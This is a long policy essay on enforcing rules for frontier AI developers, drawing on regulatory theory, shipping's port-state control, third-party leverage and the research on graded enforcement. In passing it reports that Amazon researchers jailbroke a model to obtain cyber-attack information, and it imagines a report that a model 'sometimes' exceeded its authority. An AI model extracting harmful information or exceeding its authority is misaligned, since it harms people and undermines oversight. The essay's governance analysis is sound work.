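A commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) questioned whether Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI was proportionate, but thought the breaches hard to dispute. Ireland can now pursue those breaches, at least in principle. Its record on collecting fines gives some reason for pessimism. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) cites noyb, a privacy campaign group, as saying that companies had paid only 0.6 per cent of the fines that Ireland had imposed on the largest firms by 2025. Most of the rest were under appeal, so the share could rise. Ireland does impose large fines, including one of €403 million on Google in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Irlanda, autorità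 per privacy sanziona Google per 403 milioni di euro* (2026). Other countries can also press it to impose larger ones, as in 2021, when their objections forced Ireland to raise its fine on WhatsApp, which ended at €225 million. Moving a case to Ireland is more likely to delay a penalty than to reduce it, and the delay may be worth more to a company racing its competitors.

Fixing jurisdiction on the day an authority opens formal proceedings would remove the incentive. Italy would then have kept the case, because the Garante notified OpenAI on 26 January 2024, 20 days before Ireland's recognition. This date is as easy to apply as the court's and does not require anyone to examine the breach. But national authorities might rush to open cases to keep them.

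The AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, so a developer of these models can't change its regulator by moving its European office from Paris to Dublin.

### Whether firms in other industries moved

Economists have long looked for "pollution havens", countries that attract dirty industry with weak environmental rules. Most early studies found small effects or none. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, offer two explanations. Controlling pollution is a small part of total costs for most industries, and many of the dirtiest industries are hard to move because of heavy plant, transport costs or the need to be near suppliers. Stricter American rules had a larger effect on imports in industries that could move easily.

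New investment is more mobile than existing factories. Becker and Henderson (2000), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries*, compared American counties that met federal air standards with counties that did not and therefore faced stricter rules. The stricter rules reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26 to 45 per cent, while existing factories mostly stayed.

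AI developers can move some parts of their business more easily than others. Their researchers cluster in a few cities and are hard to move, but the industry builds data centres very fast, so a rule on training could lead a developer to build its next data centre elsewhere, even if existing ones stay where they are. A safety test that costs a few million dollars would have little effect on that choice because a data centre costs far more, but a cap on computing power might change it.

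Rules on access to customers have worked better. When California set strict limits on car exhaust, manufacturers built cars to meet them and other states copied the limits. Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor, argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that the EU can set global standards partly because it regulates consumer markets, and consumers, unlike capital, do not move to escape a rule. She adds that companies extend a standard worldwide only when making one product is cheaper than making several. Some AI rules fit this condition better than others. A developer can quickly switch off a feature for European users alone, but if it must test a model's dangerous abilities before a European launch, the results also apply to that model everywhere else.

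Companies do withdraw products from small markets. When the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers because those readers were worth too little to justify the work of complying.

### Flags of convenience

Shipping regulators have faced this problem longest. A ship takes its nationality from the country that registers it, and that country, the flag state, is supposed to enforce safety rules on board. During the twentieth century many owners registered their ships in Panama and Liberia, which charged low fees and applied little scrutiny. An owner could change flag without changing the ship's route, its crew or his own address. A strict flag state therefore lost ships and the power to inspect them.

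In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker flying the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. The coast belonged to a country that had no say over the ship's registration. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed, in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, to inspect foreign ships that called at their ports, whatever flag they flew. The arrangement has grown since then and now works as follows:

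1. Inspectors check a visiting ship against international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. A ship whose flag state has not signed a convention gets no easier treatment.
2. For a minor fault they set a date by which the owner must repair it. For a dangerous one they detain the ship until the repair is done.
3. They record the result in a shared database, so the next port knows what the last one found.
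4. The ship's record, together with its age, type and flag, decides how soon it faces another inspection. The riskiest ships expect one about every six months, and the safest may go two or three years without.
5. Ships with repeated detentions can lose access to every port in the group.

This enforcement pyramid relies entirely on control over access to ports. The group also publishes white, grey and black lists of flags based on their ships' records. Because owners avoid flags that attract inspectors, the lists gave flag states a reason to reform. DeSombre (2006), in *Flagging Standards*, argues that the threat of exclusion led many open registries to raise their standards, although not to those of the strictest maritime countries. Liberia has since moved onto the white list. Port inspection was not the only cause, since insurers and cargo owners, among others, also pushed for higher standards.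 It also doesn't affect ships that avoid the participating ports, such as old tankers that carry sanctioned oil under obscure or false flags between ports with lax checks.

### Port inspections for AI

A group of countries could deal with AI developers that move elsewhere by agreeing that no developer may sell a frontier model to their businesses until one member's inspectors have checked it against a common standard. The inspectors would need the developer's test records and a secure way to run the model, wherever the developer's computers were. The group would share the results, reinspect developers with bad records sooner, and suspend sales in every member country if a developer refused to fix a serious fault.

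Countries can make leaving more expensive for the developer by enforcing together. If six countries each supply 5 per cent of its sales, leaving one of them costs it $1.4 billion a year, less than the $2.1 billion fine, while leaving all six costs $8.4 billion a year. The developer also benefits, because it faces one inspection where it might have faced six. With half a dozen developers to inspect, the countries could also pool the few people qualified to inspect them.

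Unlike a ship, which has to come into port, a chatbot reaches its users through the internet, as the Garante found with DeepSeek's website. Sales to companies are easier to stop, because a business customer signs contracts, pays invoices and has its own lawyers. Once anyone can download a model, regulators cannot control access to it, so they would have to inspect it before release, in a country that may not belong to the group. Inspectors would also miss any model that the developer never sells.

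The larger gap is the lack of a shared standard. Port inspectors enforced conventions that the flag states had mostly signed already, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Countries could begin with duties that existing laws share: publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents within a fixed time, and giving outside testers access. Similar laws already make some moves less useful to developers. For example, Illinois's law resembles California's, so a company that left San Francisco for Chicago would escape few obligations. A member country might still be tempted to admit an uninspected model, to get it sooner or to attract the developer's next data centre. The Paris group publishes inspection figures for each country, which at least makes lax enforcement visible, and an AI group could do the same.

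The United States has more control over where developers go, because American companies design most of the advanced chips used to train frontier models and the US government can decide which countries receive them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the export rules that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, most other countries could import up to 50,000 a year, or more if buyers met demanding security conditions, and China and other adversaries could get effectively none. The Trump administration withdrew the rules that May, before companies had to comply, but still requires licences to export advanced chips to many countries.

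A developer that wanted to escape American rules by training abroad would often need American permission to equip the data centre with chips. As a condition, the government could require the host country to adopt the common standard, or the developer to accept the same inspections there as at home. But it has used chip controls to compete with China, and an administration that wants light regulation at home is unlikely to demand stricter rules in Abu Dhabi. European and Australian regulators do not have the power to control these exports. Chips can also be smuggled past the controls, as the suspicions about Megaspeed suggest.

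Caputo gives another reason not to rely too heavily on chips. Chips are a useful point of control as long as progress depends on enormous training runs, which only a few companies can afford and which need machines that officials can count. If developers get more of their gains from other methods, such as giving a model longer to reason about each question, they can do more with fewer chips, more companies can compete, and officials have more places to monitor. He proposes tracking the computing power used to run models as well as to train them. This would help a regulator worried about relocation, because the computers that answer customers' questions are often near the customers, and a developer cannot move them far without slowing its service.

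## Enlisting third parties when state sanctions are weak

The companies that own the computers used to train frontier models could hurt a developer more than most regulators can. California's attorney general can seek $1 million for a breach of the state's frontier AI law, while a cloud supplier could refuse to host the developer's next training run. Governments of poor countries have often had the same problem of weak penalties and powerful companies, and John Braithwaite adapted the enforcement pyramid for them.

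### Climbing by adding partners

Severe sanctions are expensive, because a government needs inspectors, lawyers and working courts to carry them out. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, takes a way around this problem from Peter Drahos, a law scholar and his colleague at the Australian National University. Under networked escalation, the regulator raises the pressure on a company by bringing in more outside parties, while its own penalties stay the same. The published pyramid has four levels:

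1. The state leaves the company to regulate itself.
2. If that fails, the state brings in two partners.
3. If the company still does not comply, the state brings in two more.
4. The state adds another pair.

A regulator with weak sanctions can enlist campaign groups, trade associations, professional bodies, international organisations or agencies of other governments. For example, an aviation regulator in a poor country might ask the US Federal Aviation Administration to help it confront an airline that ignores safety standards. Campaign groups can also enlist partners. In another of Braithwaite's pyramids, a local human rights group first criticises an abuser on its own, then recruits partners such as Human Rights Watch, foreign embassies, United Nations agencies and an investigative journalist.

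Suppose a developer gains $290 million by skipping a safety test, as in the earlier example, and the state can fine it only $1 million. The state publishes its finding, and two large customers postpone contracts, which costs the developer $60 million. An insurer and an app store then act, costing it another $90 million, but its losses are still smaller than its gain. If two cloud suppliers then delay new computing capacity, at a cost to the developer of $200 million, its losses reach $351 million and skipping the test is no longer profitable. These figures are invented, but they show that the state may need every partner, since the developer keeps $139 million if the cloud suppliers decline.

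A dispute over AIDS drugs in South Africa comes close to a real example of a state enlisting third parties. In 1997 the country passed a law that would let it import cheaper versions of patented medicines. Drug companies sued to block it, and the US government at first took their side. In 1999 American activists disrupted Vice President Al Gore's campaign events, and Washington backed down that year. When the case came to trial in March 2001, a South African patients' group, the Treatment Action Campaign, joined it, and Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam campaigned against the companies abroad. The companies dropped the lawsuit in April. Forman (2008), in *"Rights" and wrongs*, argues that the case and the public anger over it changed how the world approached AIDS treatment in sub-Saharan Africa.

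Activists, not the state, recruited most of these partners, and nobody was following an enforcement pyramid. The South African government also had a law and a court on its side. But its opponents were richer, and they gave up because other people threatened their reputations.

Not everyone can recruit partners. In Braithwaite's diagram of a network, only two of the many members have enough contacts to escalate. He also expects companies to recruit partners, as when a firm facing demands from a powerful trade union calls on its industry association and friendly government agencies. A frontier AI developer would find such allies more easily than most firms.

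### The pyramid with three sides

Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky proposed another way to involve outsiders in their 1998 book *Smart Regulation*, which was mainly about the environment. Their pyramid has three sides. The state acts on one, companies and their industry bodies regulate themselves on another, and outsiders such as banks, insurers, customers and campaign groups apply pressure on the third. Pressure can increase on any side or move from one side to another.

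In *Designing Smart Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair cite the Forest Stewardship Council as a scheme in which third parties run every level of the enforcement pyramid. The council certifies timber from well-managed forests, and the final sanction is that customers stop buying uncertified wood.

The American nuclear industry shows how pressure can move from one side of the enforcement pyramid, industry self-regulation, to another, the state. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise their own standards. INPO educated plants, shamed poor performers in front of their peers and sent increasingly threatening letters. Some plants still did not improve, and after five years of frustration INPO turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair,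 2017) calls the Commission the "gorilla in the closet" and suggests that "co-regulation" may be a better name for the arrangement.

AI has no equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's body for inspecting its own plants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share research and information, not to inspect one another. Even if the Forum began inspecting its members, no US agency could shut down a developer whose conduct alarmed its peers.

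Gunningham and Sinclair admit that outside pressure is often hard to coordinate. A bank can question a polluter before making a loan, but afterwards its only sanction may be to demand the money back, which leaves it without a sanction for the middle of the pyramid. Similarly, an app store can send warnings about a chatbot or remove it, but has few options in between. Insurers can inspect sites, raise premiums and finally cancel a policy, but they depend on information that companies prefer to keep to themselves. Gunningham and Sinclair would have the state force companies to disclose it.

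Using every partner at once is also usually a mistake, because firms can cope with only so many demands and some measures undermine others. But where there is a danger of catastrophic or irreversible harm, they would apply several measures together without waiting for any to fail. They complain that, in practice, governments took a "grab bag" of tools from the book and were unwilling to work with campaign groups for fear of losing control.

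### Who has leverage over a frontier developer

The table lists the third parties that could put pressure on an AI developer. The speeds are rough estimates and assume that the party has already decided to act.

| Party | What it could withhold | How quickly | Reason to act | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud suppliers | Computing for training and for serving customers | Days | Blame if an attack comes from their machines | Income from the developer, and often shares in it |
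| Chip suppliers | New chips | Months, because the developer keeps the chips it has | Fear of stricter export controls | Sales, and shares in some developers |
| App stores | Downloads and updates | Days | Their own rules on harmful apps | Commission, and Google sells a rival chatbot |
| Large customers | New contracts and renewals | Days for new contracts, months for old ones | Risk to their own data and customers | Dependence on the model |
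| Insurers | Cover, or a low premium | At the yearly renewal | They pay the claims | Competition for premiums |
| Auditors and evaluators | A favourable report | Weeks or months | Their reputation for independence | The developer may pay them and controls their access |
| Investors and stock exchanges | New money, or a listing | At the next funding round or share sale | Losses after an accident or lawsuit | Profit from fast growth, and listing fees |
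| Employees | Their work, and their silence | Days | Conscience, and their own reputations | Shares in the company |
| Foreign regulators | Access to their markets | Weeks to years | Protecting their own public | Hope of investment from the developer |

Cloud suppliers have the most direct leverage. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Google, Apple and Amazon cut off the social network Parler within about three days, and Parler took five weeks to return with a new host. A supplier can also withdraw only some of its services. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit, seven weeks after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's systems. Microsoft continued to serve the rest of the defence ministry.

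Neither customer was worth much to its supplier compared with a frontier AI developer. Suppose a developer pays a cloud company $12 billion a year, a quarter of it profit, and the cloud company also owns $50 billion of the developer's shares. Cutting the developer off for a month would cost the supplier $250 million in profit. If the news lowered the share price by 1 per cent, the supplier would lose another $500 million. The total, $750 million, exceeds the largest fine the European Commission could impose on a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. The supplier could recover some of this by selling the idle capacity to someone else, but it would still lose money.

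The suppliers a regulator might enlist against a frontier AI developer often have a financial stake in it. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the restructuring in October 2025, and Google held about 14 per cent of Anthropic earlier that year. The chipmaker Nvidia has invested in xAI and announced investments in OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Cloud suppliers also have little leverage over Google and Meta, which own their data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic each buy from several suppliers, so one supplier's refusal to serve them would slow them but probably not stop them.

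Employees can act faster than investors and know more than auditors, but their interests can lead them to support or oppose checks on their employer. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days. The board existed to put the company's charitable mission ahead of profit, so the staff used their leverage against an internal check on the company. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

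Braithwaite suggests that weak states could pay insiders to come forward. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf. The Justice Department may take over the case, in which case the insider receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered. If the department declines, the insider can continue alone for a share of about 30 per cent. The department recovered more than $12 billion under the Act between its revision in 1986 and 2003.

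When a whistleblower's bounty is a share of the fine, a small fine gives people little reason to report. A quarter of California's $1 million maximum is $250,000, which would hardly compensate a senior engineer for losing a job and unsold shares. A quarter of a $600 million European fine would be $150 million. A reward that large might tempt someone to let a small breach grow before reporting it, but a legislature could prevent this by capping the reward and reducing it for delay.

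### What third parties did in 2025 and 2026

App stores mostly left it to governments to act first. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores in January 2025, the same week the Italian data protection authority blocked the service. A year later, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X from their stores, but neither company did. Google may have had a legitimate reason not to act, since removing a competitor's chatbot would have looked self-interested.

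Government customers acted more readily. Australia banned DeepSeek from its official devices in February 2025 over security concerns, and several other governments imposed similar bans. DeepSeek lost little revenue because it was not selling much to these governments. A developer with large public contracts would lose far more, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows, although in that case the Pentagon objected that Anthropic had put too many limits on its model.

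Insurers limited their own exposure to AI risk without pressing developers to improve. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Such an exclusion applies however careful a developer is, so it gives developers no reason to improve. A month earlier the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, a figure that one of its sources disputed. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI earns that much in about a day and a half, so the threat of losing the policy would have put little pressure on it.

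A state could give insurers more influence over AI developers by requiring developers to carry insurance, as Gunningham and Sinclair suggest for activities with a high environmental risk. American states regulate insurance, so California and New York already have authority over the companies that would write the policies. An insurer that had to cover $10 billion of damage would want to see a developer's test results before setting the premium. But the premium would be hard to calculate, because there is no long record of AI accidents.

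METR and Redwood Research contributed facts as outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, but neither could withhold anything that OpenAI needed. They also relied on OpenAI for access, and a nonprofit that publishes unwelcome findings risks losing access in the next case.

Employees had one clear success, when their objections led OpenAI's Greg Brockman to drop his $25 million political donation. He could give way easily because they were not asking him to delay a product launch.

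### Amazon's telephone calls

The most consequential intervention came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Its researchers had found the jailbreak that preceded the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Axios reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June and shared its research, but does not name the caller. The *Wall Street Journal* identified the caller as Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The *Journal* reported that he told the Treasury secretary that Amazon's researchers had used Fable to obtain information about cyber-attacks, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). According to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a single source told Reuters that Jassy was among several technology leaders who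 raised concerns.

All these accounts rely on unnamed people, but several newsrooms reached the same conclusion and Amazon did not deny it. A spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. It is less certain that the calls alone caused the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists officials' worries about unauthorised Chinese access. Axios reports that at least five other companies contacted officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

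Amazon had a strong reason to keep quiet. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. A warning deserves more weight when it hurts the person giving it. But Amazon is also a major supplier to the federal government, sells its own AI models and could have faced blame if attackers had used Fable through its cloud. Its interests were too mixed for anyone to infer its motive from its shareholding.

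The five unnamed companies are harder to judge. In the earlier example, where a new model raises a developer's annual revenue of $70 billion by 5 per cent, an 18-day suspension costs the developer about $170 million, some of which would go to its rivals. If any of the five callers sold a competing model, officials needed to know that before relying on what it said.

### When outsiders can replace a sanction

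In the Fable case, Amazon supplied information and the Commerce Department imposed the sanction. INPO's appeal to the nuclear regulator worked the same way. Outsiders may notice a problem long before an inspector would, so reporting it to the state is useful, but it achieves little if the state has no sanction to apply. If Amazon had called California instead, the attorney general could have sought at most $1 million, and only after finding that Anthropic had broken a rule.

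Oil tanker regulation provides the best evidence that third parties can take over enforcement. Governments had tried to stop ships from deliberately discharging oil at sea by fining them, but officials could rarely prove who was responsible. Gunningham and Sinclair, citing research by Ronald Mitchell, describe this approach as almost wholly ineffective. A later rule required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so that it never mixed with oil. Shipbuilders, insurers and the classification societies that certify ships could all check for the tanks, and none of them gained if an owner left the tanks out. Owners needed the services of all three, and the rule succeeded even though the equipment was expensive.

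The state still had to write that rule, but the outsiders spared it the effort of catching offenders one by one. Under a similar rule for AI, a hidden failure would show up as a missing document. A law could require every developer to hold a current report from an approved outside tester before it starts a very large training run. Cloud suppliers would ask for the report before providing computers, insurers before writing a policy, and large customers before signing a contract. A developer that trains on its own machines would escape these checks until it sought insurance or customers. A cloud supplier with shares in the developer might accept a poor report, so the state would have to penalise suppliers that did not check.

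Third parties are less reliable when each must wait for another to act. Suppose an evaluator must notice a problem, a journalist must then report it, and a customer must then react, and each does so 70 per cent of the time. The developer then faces pressure in only 34 per cent of cases. If each could instead discover the problem and act alone, with the same 70 per cent chance, at least one would do so 97 per cent of the time. This assumes they have separate sources of information. If all three relied on the developer's safety report, one omission could mislead them all.

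A legislature could back up a voluntary scheme by deciding in advance what happens if it fails. Australia let its industry phase out certain ozone-damaging chemicals voluntarily, but wrote into law quotas that would start automatically if the industry missed its targets. It set those targets so that the quotas would start well before the country broke its treaty commitments. Congress could likewise write into law compulsory audits for any signatory to the White House accord that had not appointed an independent auditor by a fixed date.

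### Who checks the third parties

Braithwaite wants regulators, courts, campaign groups and companies to hold each other to account in a circle, rather than have a single authority at the top watch everyone else. Something like this happened in South Africa, where the Treatment Action Campaign helped the government fight a lawsuit by drug companies. After the companies withdrew the suit, the campaign sued the government for restricting a drug that protects babies from their mothers' HIV, and won in the Constitutional Court in 2002.

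In AI, the network of third parties has few separate members. Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor, and also sells services to the government that it warned. Partners who all want the same thing can become a danger themselves. The political scientist Rod Rhodes told Braithwaite that such networks are a kind of oligopoly, which favours some interests and shuts others out. In *Networked governance*, Braithwaite accepts that networks can come to dominate people and need constant renewal. He adds that someone has to coordinate them, and that the state is sometimes the best one to do it.

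The Fable calls had no such coordinator. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Private calls over less than a day therefore helped produce a rule that Congress had declined to write. Anthropic could reply to Amazon's research, which it knew about, but not to callers whose names it did not have.

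Officials could fix much of this without new laws. They could keep a record of each warning, ask the caller to disclose any shares in the developer or competing products, and give the developer the substance of the complaint within a day, leaving out details that would help an attacker. An employee who asks for anonymity out of fear of retaliation should get it, but a company worth more than a trillion dollars has less need of it.

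A supplier that cuts off a developer on its own should name the rule the developer broke and say what would restore service. If rival suppliers agree to refuse a customer, they may be taking part in an illegal boycott under American competition law, so cloud companies would be safer following a published government rule than a private agreement.

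## Testing whether graded enforcement works

Under the theory behind the enforcement pyramid, firms should comply better if a regulator persuades first and punishes those that refuse to cooperate than if it always persuades or always punishes. The same prediction applies whether the pressure on a developer comes from the state or from its suppliers. Researchers have rarely tested the theory as a whole, as Nielsen and Parker (2009) pointed out in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*. Earnhart and Glicksman (2015) described a similar gap in environmental law, where few studies had compared coercive with cooperative enforcement.

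### What Australian firms reported

Nielsen and Parker surveyed large Australian businesses in 2004 and 2005 about the ACCC, the competition regulator. They sent questionnaires to 2,321 firms and received 999 usable replies, a response rate of 43 per cent.

The study tested two versions of responsive regulation, one based on tit for tat and the other on restorative justice. In restorative justice, an offender acknowledges and repairs the harm, and the authority treats the offender with respect. Firms described how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission had reacted to them during an investigation and how they had reacted in turn.

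Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that tit for tat took place. Where it did, they found a small amount of evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but none that it improved their attitudes. They found clearer evidence that restorative treatment improved attitudes, but none that it improved behaviour.

This suggests that tit for tat is hard to carry out. It does not refute the strategy, because the regulator seldom used it. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, found some likely reasons for the difficulty. Inspectors used different styles in comparable cases, and obstacles kept them from using the most suitable one. Firms also tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors meant to be. An AI developer might likewise mistake a regulator's routine question for the start of a prosecution.

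### Strong, fair or both

Allan Fels, who chaired the ACCC from 1995 to 2003, publicised its cases so aggressively that critics accused it of "trial by media". He thought a regulator needed public support to withstand lobbying and needed firms to fear it. *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen 2011) used the same survey to find out which opinions of the regulator were associated with good compliance.

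Respondents rated the ACCC from 1 to 5 on the likelihood and severity of its enforcement and on its strategic sense, fairness, willingness to accommodate firms and open-mindedness. A clustering program then sorted 898 firms into three groups, one of which found the ACCC threatening. The table compares the other two groups with that one, after allowing for differences in size, resources, management and past contact with the regulator.

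| How firms saw the ACCC | Share of firms | Enforcement rating | Fairness rating | Day-to-day compliance management | Attitudes to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening | 46% | 3.49 | 2.80 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Unthreatening | 35% | 2.57 | 3.28 | Worse | No better |
| Professional | 19% | 3.52 | 3.88 | No significant difference | Better |

Firms in the "professional" group saw the ACCC as both strong and fair, as a responsive regulator wants. They felt a stronger duty to obey the law and reported less game-playing and resistance than the firms that felt threatened. But they were not significantly better at managing compliance, which includes investigating failures and acting on compliance advice. Firms that did not fear the ACCC managed compliance worse, even though they saw it as fairer than the threatened firms did.

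On this evidence, a credible threat matters more than fairness for compliance work, but less for attitudes. An AI regulator would still want good attitudes, because it depends on developers to report their failures voluntarily. The survey did not measure whether firms did that.

Parker and Nielsen also tested each opinion separately. Firms that thought the ACCC understood business and concentrated on important problems felt a stronger duty to obey the law, but the fairness rating made no significant difference to that sense of duty. The more a firm expected the ACCC to change its mind, avoid court and tolerate resistance, the worse its compliance management was. This fits Braithwaite's warning that companies exploit a regulator that only persuades.

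Firms' own characteristics mattered more than their opinions of the regulator. Group membership alone explained 8 per cent of the variation in compliance management, and adding size, resources, managerial oversight and past contact raised this to 36 per cent. Firms with more resources managed compliance better and felt a stronger duty to obey, but were also more resistant. Parker and Nielsen suspect that in-house lawyers explain the resistance. Frontier AI developers have plenty of money and lawyers, so a regulator could expect both good compliance management and stubborn opposition from the same company.

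The findings on attitudes are weaker than they look. The scales for game-playing and resistance had only two questions each, and their reliability scores were 0.28 and 0.27, far below the usual minimum of 0.7. The scale for duty to obey the law scored 0.85, so that result is firmer. A single survey also cannot establish cause and effect. For example, a firm with conscientious managers may think the regulator is fair because its dealings with the regulator are easier.

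### Reviews and studies of other regulators

In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of ways to deter corporate crime. They grouped the treatments into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of treatments. Of the treatments used alone, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and the effect was not consistent across types of study. They likened the approach they favoured to Braithwaite's responsive regulation and to programmes for deterring gang violence.

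This supports a pyramid only indirectly, because a pyramid specifies the order of treatments, and a regulator that advises, inspects and fines every firm in the same month is also mixing treatments. Schell-Busey and colleagues asked researchers to define corporate crime more consistently and to evaluate specific programmes. 3ie, an organisation that assesses evaluation research, rates confidence in their review as low. It gives a high rating to *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by much the same team, but its literature search dates from 2012.

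Other research, including *Responsive Enforcement Strategy and Corporate Compliance with Disclosure Regulations* (Choi, Chen and colleagues, 2016), has examined what companies disclose. Disclosure suits this kind of research because regulators' letters and companies' answers leave a written record. Duan, Li and colleagues (2021) studied letters that the Shanghai Stock Exchange sent to companies between 2013 and 2018. Share prices fell in response to the letters and the companies' replies. The companies addressed each point the exchange raised, but the information available about them did not significantly improve. An AI developer could likewise answer every question from the European Commission without giving officials a much better idea of what its models can do.

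*The Tone from Above*, a study of whether a supportive message from the regulator improves reporting, describes a weakness of threats as a way to improve reporting. A firm can satisfy the minimum requirement with approximate figures, and officials may struggle to show that the figures are bad enough to punish. They would have the same difficulty with an AI developer's report that a model "sometimes" exceeded its authority.

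Some evidence also supports easing scrutiny when firms cooperate, although this makes cheating easier to hide. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied the American 33/50 programme, which asked firms to cut their pollution voluntarily. Their results suggest that firms that joined received lighter scrutiny, and that the prospect of it encouraged firms to take part.

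Most of this research measured opinions, management practices or paperwork, not harm. The Australian survey, for instance, did not count customers overcharged by cartels. It also treated any firm with at least 100 employees as large. Google has well over 100,000 employees, and few of the surveyed firms could match its political influence.

Comparing regulators' case files would not show whether graded enforcement works, because regulators use their harshest sanctions on the worst firms, which are the most likely to offend again whatever the sanction. Harsh sanctions can therefore look ineffective even when they work.

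### Really responsive regulation

Baldwin and Black argue that a regulator should respond to more than a firm's compliance. Under what they call "really responsive regulation", it would also take account of:

- the firm's outlook, including its culture and its understanding of the rules
- the institutions around the regulator, such as legislatures, courts and other agencies
- how its tools affect one another
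- its own performance
- changes in any of these

The main example is English sea fishing. Quotas led fishermen to throw dead fish back into the sea. They thought this was unnatural, so they were likely to land the fish without declaring them, which made the data that officials used to check compliance unreliable. Similarly, if AI engineers thought a test was pointless, they could run it carelessly and file the result, which would also give officials unreliable data.

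Tools can also work against each other. Britain's environment and farming department prosecuted farmers under vague rules about cultivating untouched land. Because of the litigation, it lost the cooperation of the National Farmers' Union, and its advisory work became harder.

Baldwin and Black divide enforcement into five tasks. The table gives an example of each from fishing and a similar risk for AI.

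| Task | Problem in English fishing | Similar risk for an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Detect bad conduct | Officials could inspect only a small share of boats | Officials see only the incidents that developers report |
| Develop tools | England did not put observers on boats, as some countries did | Officials have no right to place examiners inside a developer |
| Apply the tools | Inspectors concentrated on known risks and could miss new ones | Officials test for familiar dangers only |
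| Assess the results | Officials counted inspections and prosecutions because they could not measure compliance | Officials count letters sent and frameworks published |
| Modify the approach | The department could not easily move staff to where it needed them | Officials keep testing for last year's models |

Failure at the first task, detecting breaches, undermines the others. Because nobody knew how many fishing breaches went undetected, the department couldn't tell whether its enforcement worked or whether it needed new tools.

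The number of breaches a regulator finds is a misleading measure of its success. Suppose AI developers commit 50 breaches in a year and officials find 20 per cent of them, or 10. The next year, better enforcement cuts the true number to 30, and better inspections help officials find 60 per cent of those, or 18. Recorded breaches have risen by 80 per cent even though actual breaches have fallen by 40 per cent.

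Officials can estimate how many breaches go undetected with a method biologists use to count fish. Biologists mark one catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose computing logs reveal 20 breaches and confidential staff interviews reveal 15, with five on both lists. The interviews found a quarter of the breaches in the logs. If they also found a quarter of all breaches, the total is 60, of which officials know about 30. The true total is probably higher if both methods tend to find the same conspicuous breaches.

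Baldwin and Black anticipate the complaint that their framework is too eclectic because it does not tell a regulator which approach to prefer. They reply that the best mixture of approaches depends on the setting, and that their questions help a regulator find it. That is useful advice for officials, but a theory that recommends whatever works in each setting is almost impossible to disprove. The enforcement pyramid makes a more definite prediction, which a regulator could test.

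### A test for AI oversight

A regulator with six developers could test graded enforcement by comparing how each developer behaves under an enforcement pyramid and under fixed penalties. Comparing three developers under one system with three under the other would not work, because one unusual company could decide the result. The test would cover two minor duties, such as reporting incidents on time and keeping complete test records. Three developers, chosen by lot, would face graded enforcement for late reports and fixed penalties for incomplete records, and the other three would face the reverse. After 18 months the two groups would swap.

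Under graded enforcement, officials would begin with a private warning and a repair date, move to a public warning and end with a daily fine. Under fixed penalties, the same daily fine would start at once. The fine would have to be large enough to matter to the company, or the test would compare two negligible threats. Every developer would receive both treatments in turn, which largely answers the objection of unfairness. Officials would deal with serious breaches outside the test.

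For every breach, they would record:

1. how they found it, and how long after it began
2. how serious it was, in the judgement of someone who does not know which developer was responsible
3. the sanction they chose, and whether the rules of the test called for a different one
4. what the developer expected to happen if it refused to cooperate
5. the date on which an outsider confirmed the repair
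6. whether the developer committed the same kind of breach within a year
7. when they lifted the sanction, and why

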